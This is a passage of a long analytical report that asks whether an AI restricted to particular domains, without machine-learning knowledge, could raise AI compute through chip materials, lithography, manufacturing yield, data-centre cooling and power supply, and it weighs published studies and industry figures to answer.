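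A general-purpose AI model can already weigh a material's properties against the difficulty of making it. Pires and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to their crystal database, their prediction models and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions, and asked for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. Its first choice, a strontium tin sulfide, had good electrical properties, but the model found that the best synthesis would release only 6 meV per atom. It concluded that the strontium and tin would probably mix, and moved on to another compound. The task took 4 minutes and 20 seconds. With web search alone, the same model proposed candidates already discussed in the literature.

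### Searches aimed at chips

Much of the computer search for wiring materials uses little or no AI. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (Maeng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used quantum calculations to narrow 2,106 ruthenium compounds to 61 candidates. A related screening, *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (2026), chose 13 compounds from a shortlist of 143, but only six beat copper on the calculated measures.

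Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, looked for a different kind of conductor. In some crystals, called topological, electrons can flow along the surface and are hard to scatter. Thinning such a wire removes its interior but leaves the surface, so its resistivity can fall. To measure the surface's share, Tyner and colleagues simulated wires of different widths and fitted a straight line:

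**T = T_S + W × g**

A wire's ability to transmit electrons is T = gW + T_S, where W is the wire's width, g is the contribution of each unit of width, and T_S is the surface's contribution, which remains at zero width. If T is 20 at a width of 8 and 12 at a width of 4, then g is 2 and T_S is 4. Copper's surface contributes very little. The best candidates included titanium sulfide, zirconium diboride and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten.

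Tyner and colleagues used machine learning only at the end, when they trained a model on about 3,000 simulated values to assess further compounds quickly. The simulations assume a temperature of absolute zero. The team knew of no report that anyone had made titanium sulfide in the predicted form.

The most striking measured result came from conventional laboratory work. In *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, published in *Science* in January 2025, Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) deposited films of niobium phosphide at 400 °C, cool enough for a partly finished chip to survive. Including the supporting niobium layer, resistivity fell from about 200 micro-ohm centimetres (µΩ·cm) in an 80 nm film to 51 µΩ·cm in a 1.5 nm film. Without the niobium's contribution, the thinner film's resistivity was 34 µΩ·cm. Ordinary metals of similar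 thickness typically reach about 100 µΩ·cm.

Niobium phosphide may be ready before chip wires are thin enough to benefit from it. Its advantage appears only in films thinner than about 5 nm, and the roadmap's narrowest wires will still be about 6 nm wide in 2035. Its best figure also excludes a supporting layer 4 nm thick. For an alternative material, nickel-aluminium, imec has measured a resistivity of 11.5 µΩ·cm in a film 7.7 nm thick, R&D World reports.

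One of its discoverers, Akash Ramdas, has since moved to AI-led search. He co-founded Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up that wants new materials to keep pace with AI's demand for compute, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026). The company is looking for electrical insulators that carry heat well, so that chip makers can stack memory closer to processors.

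In Discovered Materials' benchmark, seven AI models produced more than 500 candidate materials that passed computer screening. A language model then scored the proposed recipes for making them against experts' criteria and rated one as plausible, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). By October 2026 the company was trying to make that material but had announced no success.

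The finds so far divide as follows:

| Material | Use | Who or what found it | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium dioxide | gate insulator | conventional research | in chips since 2007 |
| Ruthenium | wires | conventional research | test lines about 10 nm wide |
| Nickel-aluminium | wires | conventional research | measured films |
| Niobium phosphide | wires | conventional research | measured films |
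| Molybdenum disulfide | channels | conventional research | laboratory transistors |
| Ruthenium and cobalt compounds | wires | quantum calculations | calculated properties |
| Titanium sulfide | wires | quantum simulation | calculated properties |
| Discovered Materials' candidate | insulator | AI models | one plausible recipe |

So far this record gives little support to premise 1 of the open-route view, that a restricted AI can find materials that increase compute. A domain-restricted AI could work on resistivity, stability and furnace temperatures without knowing how AI models learn, so a lack of machine learning knowledge is not the obstacle. It would also have many existing calculations to start from, since the database Pires and colleagues use includes about 159,000 entries for two-dimensional materials.

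### What a better wire is worth

A better metal would raise E, the FLOP per joule in the compute formula, by less than one might expect from its resistivity, because charging a wire takes the same energy whatever its resistance. The savings come from losing less voltage on the way to the transistors and needing fewer amplifiers to push signals along long wires.

If, for example, these two effects used 10% of an accelerator's power and a new metal halved that amount, the chip would need 5% less power. With the server overheads used for chip layout, E would rise by about 3%, or a week's growth in training compute. The material imagined in the first section, which lets transistors work at 10% lower voltage, would raise E by about 12% with the same overheads if switching used all of the chip's power. That is less than four weeks of growth.

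New materials could matter more by preventing a slowdown. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves about 1.4-fold a year, partly because transistors and wires keep shrinking. If worse wires cut that rate to 1.3-fold, a material that restored the old rate would make chips 45% more efficient after five years than they would be without it.

### From the laboratory to the factory

Hafnium dioxide took about eight years to develop from the first promising tests into a commercial chip material, even though chemists had known the compound since the 1920s. Chip researchers reported those tests of hafnium-based gate insulators in the late 1990s. The new insulator worked badly with the silicon gates of the time, so researchers also had to find metals to replace the gates and learn to deposit the film almost one layer of atoms at a time. Intel announced a working combination in 2003 and sold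 the first chips with it in late 2007, so about half of that time came after Intel had settled on the materials.

Replacing copper is taking longer. Soulié and colleagues describe more than a decade of concentrated research, and say that the first alternatives have only recently entered commercial chips. Imec began looking beyond pure metals to compounds in 2018. Some of the remaining obstacles are routine manufacturing problems that a larger database of crystals would not solve. Researchers have made ruthenium lines 10.5 nm wide, but according to *Miniaturization of CMOS*, the lack of a good polishing process for ruthenium is holding up the usual way of forming wires.

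AI has sped up choosing candidates more than any other step, cutting months of reading and calculation to minutes. Pires and colleagues note that checking a synthesis still requires a laboratory and often takes weeks. They also found that ranking reactions by the energy they release did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions involve substances that nobody handles in air.

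Autonomous laboratories could shorten the next stage, but the fastest ones don't make the films that chips need. The A-Lab makes powders, and a German system described in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* can produce an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day but deposits them from liquids. Chip makers deposit many of their films in a vacuum, a slow method that, according to *Accelerating Materials Development via Automation, Machine Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2018), has historically slowed materials research. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* that Singapore is investing $10 million in a Materials Data Foundry, which will use AI to speed up the search for recipes, partly for semiconductors.

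The hafnium case allows a rough estimate of the time AI could save. If researchers spent two years comparing insulators before the first good tests, the whole process took ten years. An AI that named hafnium dioxide on the first day would have saved two of those years, or a fifth of the total. If automated laboratories had also halved the four years between those tests and Intel's announcement, the total saving would have been four years, or two fifths, but no autonomous laboratory has yet demonstrated that speedup for chip films.

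It would still have taken six years, mostly to make the films reliable and fit them into a factory's process. AI can help tune that process, but this is a different task from finding the material. The slow-route view is therefore right about timing for new materials, since a discovery made by AI today would probably reach data centres in the 2030s.

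## AI in lithography and chip manufacturing

A factory can adopt a better manufacturing method sooner than a new material, because the method often works on machines the factory already owns. Chip makers now use AI and faster computers to correct the patterns they print, tune the plasmas that carve those patterns into a chip, and look for defects. Some of these calculations have become tens or thousands of times faster, but the published gains on real wafers are much smaller.

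### How light prints a pattern

Factories build a chip in layers and print most of them in the same way:

1. A machine coats the silicon wafer with *photoresist*, a film that changes chemically where light hits it.
2. A lithography machine shines light onto a *mask*, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and projects a smaller image of it onto the resist.
3. A developer removes either the exposed or the unexposed resist.
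4. A plasma etches away the material that the resist no longer covers.

Light spreads out when it meets small features, which blurs the image. The size of the smallest printable feature is:

**CD = k₁λ / NA**

- **CD**, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature.
- **λ** is the wavelength of the light.
- **NA**, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect.
- **k₁** covers everything else, including the shape of the mask and the angle of the light. ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

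Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k₁ = 0.3, a machine with an NA of 0.33 can print features of 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12.3 nm. The newest machines, called High NA, have an NA of 0.55, which gives 7.4 nm. ASML advertises slightly coarser resolutions of 13 nm and 8 nm, which correspond to a k₁ of 0.32 to 0.33.

Better masks can only lower k₁, which is already close to its limit. Lowering it from 0.3 to the limit of 0.25 would shrink features by a sixth, while moving to High NA optics shrinks them by 40%. Leong (2026), in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*, reports that Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, have committed to High NA.

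A factory can also print finer patterns by splitting one layer over several exposures. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Chinese chip makers have approached the 5-nanometre class (the name of a chip generation, not a measured size) with older 193 nm light. The drawbacks are larger chips, more faulty ones and longer production times.

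### Correcting the mask

If a mask copied the wanted pattern exactly, the printed corners would come out round and the lines too short. *Optical proximity correction* distorts the mask so that the print matches the wanted pattern. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software cuts the edges of every shape into segments, simulates the print, measures how far each printed edge is from its target, and moves the segments. For example, if moving a mask edge by 1 nm shifts the printed edge by 2 nm, the software corrects a 3 nm error by moving the mask edge 1.5 nm. Each move also affects the neighbouring shapes, so the software has to repeat the simulation and correction many times.

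*Inverse lithography* drops the original shapes and searches for the mask that would print the pattern best, which may have curved edges. The results are often better, but the search typically takes about ten times as much computing. It can also get stuck on a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would be better.

*Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2026) describes a generative model that proposes several masks for each chip design. A physics-based program then refines them all and keeps the best. On designs from a 2013 contest, the method reduced edge errors by more than 20% and ran three times as fast as the best conventional program. The tests used a simplified optical model and no wafers.

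### Nvidia's cuLitho

According to Nvidia (2024), correcting all the masks for one chip can take 30 million processor-hours, or 12.5 days on 100,000 processors. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the work to GPUs. Simulating the light takes about half the running time, so even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. Nvidia's engineers therefore also had to speed up the geometric calculations, such as finding where the edges of billions of shapes cross.

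Mukhopadhyay and colleagues at Nvidia and imec tested cuLitho on 25 layouts for imec's 3-nanometre process. It ran 34 times as fast as the software on ordinary processors. They then trained a neural network to predict the corrected mask, which gave the correction loop a better starting point and halved the number of rounds. That raised the speedup to 57 times, excluding training time. On a logarithmic scale, 87% of the gain came from GPUs and better code, and 13% from AI.

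The cost savings are smaller because GPU systems are expensive. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that the cost per layer falls by a factor of 5.7. The gain in production is smaller still. Nvidia (2026) reports that cuLitho has improved TSMC's cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20–50% at the same cost of ownership. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but TSMC's existing software may have been faster than the test's baseline software, or parts of the work may still run on ordinary processors.

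Faster correction adds little compute directly. If it halved the 12.5 days, a new chip could arrive six days sooner, which is worth about 0.6% in efficiency during those days. It may save more time while a factory develops a new process, because many process changes require new corrections. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a factory correcting 30 layers a day would need 2.9 MW for this work instead of 37.6 MW. The electricity saved would power about a third of the 100 MW data centre in the first section's example.

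Parts of a wafer are always slightly out of focus, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used some of the time they had saved to correct each mask for three focus settings instead of one. This reduced the speedup from 57 times to 24 times. When imec printed the old and new masks on silicon, they did about equally well in perfect focus, but the new ones did better out of focus. The usable focus range grew from 59 to 80 nm, and the average error in feature size across that range of settings fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm.

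These masks did not print smaller features. The finest lines in the test were about 14 nm wide, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.34. The improvement came from the extra physics calculations, not the neural network, and a factory with enough time could have done them on ordinary processors. But the wider focus range should become more valuable on High NA machines, which have only about a third as much depth of focus, because depth of focus shrinks roughly with the square of NA.

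### Photoresist

Exposing a photoresist evenly is harder with EUV light. Each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and random variation in their number matters more. If a small patch of resist absorbs 100 photons on average, the number varies by about 10% from patch to patch (√100 / 100). With 400 photons it varies by only 5%, but the exposure takes four times as long in the same resist. Chemists therefore look for resists that absorb more of the light without blurring the pattern.

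Quantum chemistry programs can estimate how a molecule will absorb light and break apart before anyone makes it. According to Nvidia, TSMC runs chemistry simulations for semiconductor materials an average of 50 times as fast on GPUs. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, has cut simulations from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on one GPU. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced cuPotential, a software library that AI agents can use to simulate atoms and molecules.

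These gains are all in calculation speed rather than resist performance. A promising molecule still has to form an even film and print clean lines in a real lithography machine, so resists face much the same delays as new wiring metals.

### Engineers and algorithms at the same task

Once the pattern is in the resist, a plasma etches it into the layer below. The *recipe* for this step sets the pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and engineers find a good one largely by trial and error. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, turned this search into a game in which engineers competed with algorithms (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023).

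The task was to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide at the lowest total cost. Players chose 11 settings for each recipe, and a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet a target. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine, so a batch of four cost $5,000. Guessing was impractical because only about one random recipe in 33,000 met every target.

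The best of six professional engineers needed $105,000 to reach the target. Three algorithms used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe based on how good it is likely to be and how uncertain that prediction is. Each started with 32 random recipes, and together they beat the engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. Kanarik and colleagues let one of the failed runs continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

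The engineer and the algorithms did much better together. The engineer tried the first recipes and narrowed the range of each setting, and then an algorithm took over. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000.

Engineers were better at the start because they knew how plasmas behave. Limiting the settings to the engineers' narrower ranges was enough to make a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed. Near the target, engineers struggled to get all six measurements right at once because they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many together. If the engineer handed over too early, the algorithm had too little data. If the engineer handed over too late, they had already spent money on slow fine-tuning.

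The result comes from a simulator that Kanarik and colleagues adjusted until it roughly matched laboratory data. Richard Gottscho, one of the researchers, presented the study in a 2024 talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, whose abstract describes the simulated environment as "not precisely predictive". The cheapest method may not be the fastest, because the algorithms tested one recipe at a time while the engineers tested about four.

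The algorithms also began with no knowledge of physics. A domain-restricted AI would know a lot about plasmas and might be able to take over much of the engineer's part. Kanarik and colleagues expect built-in knowledge to let engineers hand over to the algorithm earlier. But they think finding the exact recipe will always take new data, because the settings interact in complicated ways near the target.

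### Faster simulations since 2023

Later work has tried to move more of the trials into software. A detailed etching simulation can take hours or days, so *EPreNet* (2026) uses a neural network to predict the etched shape instead. SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, has built its own model for the same purpose, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*. Its etching processes have at least five stages, and ten possible settings for each of five stages would give 100,000 combinations.

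SK hynix trains the model on a small amount of data until its results match the conventional simulation, then uses the model to generate more data. The company's team leader said that each year's products come with new machines and materials, so a model stays accurate for a much shorter time than in other industries.

Samsung has made the largest gain in speed. According to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*, it cut a simulation of heat and warping in chips from about a day to a minute or less, making it up to 4,000 times as fast. Both companies hope to catch problems before they make anything, but 박's articles give no figures for test wafers saved, so it is hard to say whether factories have repeated Kanarik and colleagues' saving outside a simulator.

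### What a better yield is worth

*Yield* is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, the yield is:

**Y = e^(−A × D)**

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If a wafer has room for 60 accelerators of 8 cm² each and has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45%, or 27 working chips. Removing a fifth of the defects raises the yield to 53%, or about 32 chips, a gain of 17%. For a phone chip of 1 cm², the same improvement would produce only 2% more working chips.

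Large accelerators therefore benefit more than most chips from cleaner manufacturing. The benefit is smaller than this example suggests, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. If chips are scarcer than electricity, making 17% more of them raises site power, P, by 17%. That equals about seven weeks of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, compared with a few days for better chip layout. The supply of memory would have to grow too.

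It is unclear how much AI can improve chip manufacturing. TSMC uses image recognition to classify defects a few nanometres across. It also feeds hundreds of thousands of process measurements into machine learning models to reduce variation between its wafers. Nvidia says this variation has fallen significantly but gives no figures for variation, defects or yield.

### What an AI could do without a factory

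The tasks differ in how far physics alone would take a domain-restricted AI:

| Task | Possible through simulation | Needs factory data or trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mask correction | most of the optics and geometry | calibration to each machine and resist |
| Photoresist | choice of molecules | film quality, roughness of printed lines |
| Etching | a rough recipe | the exact recipe for each machine |
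| Defects and yield | expected effects of known faults | nearly everything else |

Mask correction is the most promising area because the behaviour of light is well understood. An AI that could program but knew no machine learning could not have designed cuLitho's neural network, but it might have written the faster geometry code, which contributed far more. Even in mask correction, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had to calibrate their model to one ASML machine.

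Improving yield offers the largest gain in compute and depends most on private data. A defect may come from a worn part in one machine, and no one can work out from physical theory which of a thousand steps caused it. An AI would need sensor records and labelled images, which chip makers guard closely. It could analyse them with ordinary statistics, so the obstacle is access to a factory rather than machine learning knowledge.

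Better simulations may reduce this dependence. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (2026) describes a future in which engineers do most experiments in software and use a few physical runs to calibrate and check the simulations. SK hynix's experience suggests that engineers would have to repeat those runs whenever a machine or material changed. Until simulations reach that point, an AI developer that wanted to improve manufacturing would need to partner with a chip maker, whose other customers would probably share the benefit.

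## AI and the energy and cooling of data centres

A chip factory that raises its yield adds compute only if data centres have enough electricity to run the extra chips, and many do not. AI could ease the shortage by making cooling more efficient, which leaves more power for the computers, or by helping to generate more electricity. Google put AI in direct control of cooling at several data centres in 2018, and AI controllers have since run experimental fusion reactors. AI has so far achieved more in cooling than in power generation, but data centres that already cool efficiently have little energy left to save there.

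### Why electricity limits compute

According to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), the power supplied to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the capacity of the US grid has grown by 2% a year. The comparison exaggerates the problem slightly, because data centres started from almost nothing. But they took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so another year of 19% growth would take up nearly 1% more, or about half of what the grid adds in a year.

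Plans for new sites are large compared with what exists. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need about 30 GW, including servers and cooling. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, and names power grids rather than chips as the bottleneck. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss their one-to-two-year timelines. Projects also face opposition from voters, who rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

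Chips are scarce too. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that will probably last until at least the end of 2027. A site with spare chips but no spare power can use each megawatt saved on cooling to run another megawatt of computers, while a site waiting for chips only gets a lower electricity bill.

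Power may become the tighter limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25-fold a year. If chips also became 1.4 times as efficient each year, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold now. Efficiency gains would account for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, up from about 30% now. The IEA's projection may be too low, since this electricity use rose by 50% in 2025.

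### The limit on savings from PUE

Cooling and electrical losses enter the compute formula through PUE. At the first section's 100 MW site, reducing PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would raise the power available to the computers from 83.3 to 90.9 MW, enough for about 9% more compute. Reducing it to 1, the lowest possible value, would allow 20% more compute than at 1.2. That one-time gain equals about six weeks of growth in training compute.

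Older sites have more to gain. According to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the industry average PUE is 1.52, but large new sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. AI companies mostly use new sites. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the industry made its biggest efficiency gain in the 2010s by moving work out of inefficient company data centres.

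The table shows how much extra compute a site could run on the same power. The middle column assumes a 15% cut in overhead (PUE minus 1), the best result that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published for AI-run cooling.

| Starting PUE | Gain from a 15% cut in overhead | Gain from a perfect PUE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 5.4% | 52% |
| 1.3 | 3.6% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 1.4% | 10% |

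### AI control of cooling plants

A large cooling plant has pumps, chillers (in effect, refrigerators) and cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. Their settings affect each other. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance changes with the weather and the amount of heat to be removed. Most plants follow fixed rules that can't cover every case.

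Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a system trained on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. One group of neural networks predicted the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE) under different settings. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the system from recommending anything unsafe. Operators made the recommended changes by hand.

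In a test at one working data centre, the system reduced cooling energy by 40%. Total overhead fell by 15%, because cooling is only part of it. From a starting PUE of 1.2, this would lower PUE to 1.17 and allow 2.6% more compute, or about six days of growth. The published graph covers a single day. PUE fell when the team switched the system on and rose when they switched it off, but one day is weak evidence of performance over a year.

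The 2018 version controlled the equipment directly. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, it chose new settings every five minutes and rejected any with high uncertainty. A local control system checked each instruction again, and operators could take over at any time. Average savings were around 30%. DeepMind accepted smaller savings in order to keep the system within a narrower, safer range of settings. If cooling made up the same share of overhead as in 2016, the gain at a PUE of 1.2 would be 1.9%.

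The most careful test took place outside data centres. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Google's method to a university's cooling plant and to a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their system went through these steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were running.
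2. It generated 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings.
3. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use, and whether it would break any of 24 limits on conditions in the plant.
4. The system discarded the risky combinations and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tried one it was less sure of, to learn from the result.

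Luo and colleagues tested the AI system at two sites for three months each, alternating daily between it and each plant's ordinary rules. They had tuned those rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Energy use was 9% lower under AI control at one site and 13% lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 13% saving came from the mixed-use building, and cautions that two field trials are not a lasting, widespread deployment.

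Savings of 9% to 13% in cooling energy would add only 0.6% to 0.8% to the compute of a site with a PUE of 1.2. AI data centres might save even less, because the system did worst in hot weather and at high load, when the machines were close to their maximum and there were few choices left. But Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand is steadier, and so easier to predict, at Google's data centres than in commercial buildings.

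Meta later replaced some of the trial and error by training its controller in a physics-based simulation of a data centre. In 2024 it reported that a pilot had reduced the energy used by supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%. Fans account for only part of the cooling energy, so the effect on compute is again small.

### Cooling inside the chip

Heat also limits what engineers can build. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Many AI chips now sit under *cold plates*, metal plates with liquid running through them, but several layers of packaging between the plate and the silicon hold heat in. A Microsoft manager quoted in Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter* thinks that in as little as five years, companies still relying heavily on cold plates could be stuck.

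Microsoft's alternative is *microfluidics*. Engineers etch channels about as wide as a human hair into the back of the chip and pump coolant through them. Microsoft worked with the Swiss start-up Corintis, which used AI to help design channels that branch like the veins of a leaf and send more coolant to the hottest spots.

In laboratory tests in 2025, the channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. These results are consistent because temperature rise is roughly proportional to power. A chip that used to warm by 60 °C would warm by only 21 °C, so it could use 2.9 times as much power (1 / 0.35) before it warmed by 60 °C again. Most of the improvement probably comes from putting liquid inside the silicon, since Microsoft gives no figure for how much better the AI-assisted design is than straight channels.

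Microsoft has cooled a working server by running liquid through tiny channels in the chip, but has not yet put the method into production. The channels must be deep enough not to clog and shallow enough not to weaken the chip, and the package must not leak. The team went through four designs in a year. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) also cites research in which such channels removed more than a kilowatt of heat per square centimetre.

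Better heat removal can add compute in ways that the PUE limit does not cover:

- **Faster clocks.** A cooler chip can run faster, which is useful where chips are scarcer than electricity. If voltage has to rise in step with clock speed, power rises with the cube of the speed. Running 10% faster then takes 33% more power, and the chip does 17% less work per joule.
- **Less leakage and fewer fans.** Transistors leak less current when they are cool. Liquid cooling also replaces the fans inside servers, which PUE counts as part of the computers' own power. Both changes raise E, the FLOP per joule.
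- **Stacked chips.** Placing memory on top of a processor shortens the distance that data must travel, but traps heat between the layers. Coolant flowing between the layers could make taller stacks practical. If faster memory raised utilisation from 0.4 to 0.5, compute would rise by 25%, more than a perfect PUE would add in the same example.

Stacking is the most promising of these, though the 25% is only an illustration and cooling would be only partly responsible for it. Engineers still have to design the stacked chip and find a way to manufacture it.

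AI has also helped find a new coolant. In 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI research software had identified a fluid for *immersion cooling*, in which whole computers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The search took about 200 hours, and chemists then made the fluid and used it to cool a running PC. Its main advantage is that it contains no PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants found in some other coolants. This could make immersion cooling easier to adopt, but it is not evidence that the fluid removes heat better than other coolants.

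### Fusion

P, the site's power, has no upper limit comparable to the limit on improving PUE. The most ambitious way to increase P is fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A *tokamak* holds the fuel as an extremely hot gas, or plasma, inside a ring of magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so the magnets need constant adjustment.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a research tokamak in Lausanne. They trained the neural network entirely in a simulator. On the real machine it read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind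 of instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

Neither experiment produced electricity. A power plant needs precise control, but also stronger magnets, walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and a supply of fuel. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that has worked with DeepMind on plasma control since 2025, aims to open a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from the plant. At a PUE of 1.2, this would be enough to run computers that draw 167 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at the largest current site, in New Carlisle, can already draw about 1,037 MW.

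### Grids and batteries

AI could help sooner by increasing how much power existing lines can carry. A line's capacity depends on how hot the wire gets, so it can safely carry more on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one. Operators often use a fixed limit that assumes bad conditions, but sensors and forecasting software can set the limit hour by hour. The IEA estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that such methods could add up to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. That is several times what all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need, but much of it would be far from data centres, and it would help only where power stations have electricity to send.

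Data centres also leave much of their capacity idle. Gartner forecasts for 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware, put their peak demand at 132 GW and their consumption at 565 terawatt-hours, an average of about 64 GW. The IEA suggests offering faster grid connections to sites that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. If a site could open a year early by halving its power use for 100 hours a year, it would gain about 99.4% of a full year's compute.

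Batteries make such agreements easier and smooth out the demand of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. AI has begun to help find battery materials. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used it to narrow 32 million candidates to 18, and the laboratory built a small working battery with one of them. A new battery material still needs years of testing and manufacturing work. Existing batteries can already serve both purposes, so better chemistry would mainly reduce costs.

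Many developers plan to burn natural gas on site rather than wait for the grid. AI research can do little to speed up these projects. The IEA finds that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are in short supply after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

### Comparison with chip efficiency

Improving data centre cooling matters much less than improving chips. Lowering power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.2 to a perfect 1 is equivalent to between six and seven months of ordinary progress in chip efficiency, and DeepMind's 2016 cooling result is equivalent to about four weeks.

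Electricity supply matters more than either, because most of the growth in compute comes from running more machines. But AI research has contributed very little to that growth so far. Companies have obtained power by paying for grid connections, turbines and existing power stations. If AI-managed grids let data centres draw 10% more power, and there were chips to use it, compute would rise by 10%, or about four weeks of growth in the world's AI computing capacity. This could happen within a few years. Fusion might eventually add more, but not before the 2030s, which fits the slow-route view.

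### What the AI would have to know

Nearly all of this work is possible without machine learning knowledge. The cooling controllers learn about water, weather and pumps. A domain-restricted AI could instead write a physical model of each plant and use it to calculate the best settings. Luo and colleagues avoided this approach because engineers would have to build and maintain a detailed model for every building, but a capable AI could do that work.

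The sudden swings in power use are a partial exception, because they occur as AI training runs alternate between calculation and communication. Even so, the data centre's operator could give the AI a record of power use over time without explaining what the computers were doing. Designing a cooling channel likewise requires a map of the chip's hot spots but no information about the model running on it.

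Few of these advances would benefit AI alone. Luo and colleagues' controller saved energy for shops and a clinic, and a fusion plant could supply any customer on the grid. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so if customers shared new power in proportion to their use, about 97% of it would go outside data centres. AI companies may get more than their share, since they can pay more than most other customers and are already signing contracts for unbuilt plants.

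## Whether designing AI chips requires knowledge of machine learning

Engineers build accelerators for one kind of program, whereas cooling plants and power stations work the same way whatever the computers are calculating. So if a lack of machine learning knowledge is a serious handicap anywhere in hardware, it should be in deciding what an accelerator contains. The closed-route view depends on it being a handicap there, and the history of Nvidia's chips partly supports that. About half of their progress came from arithmetic shortcuts that work only because neural networks tolerate errors. But a designer can build the circuits for these shortcuts without knowing why they are useful.

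### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In the ten years after 2012, the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip for running neural networks rose from about 4 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes the gain to four factors, which multiply to 1,000. The table gives each factor's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For example, number formats contributed a factor of 16, so their share is log 16 / log 1,000 = 40%.

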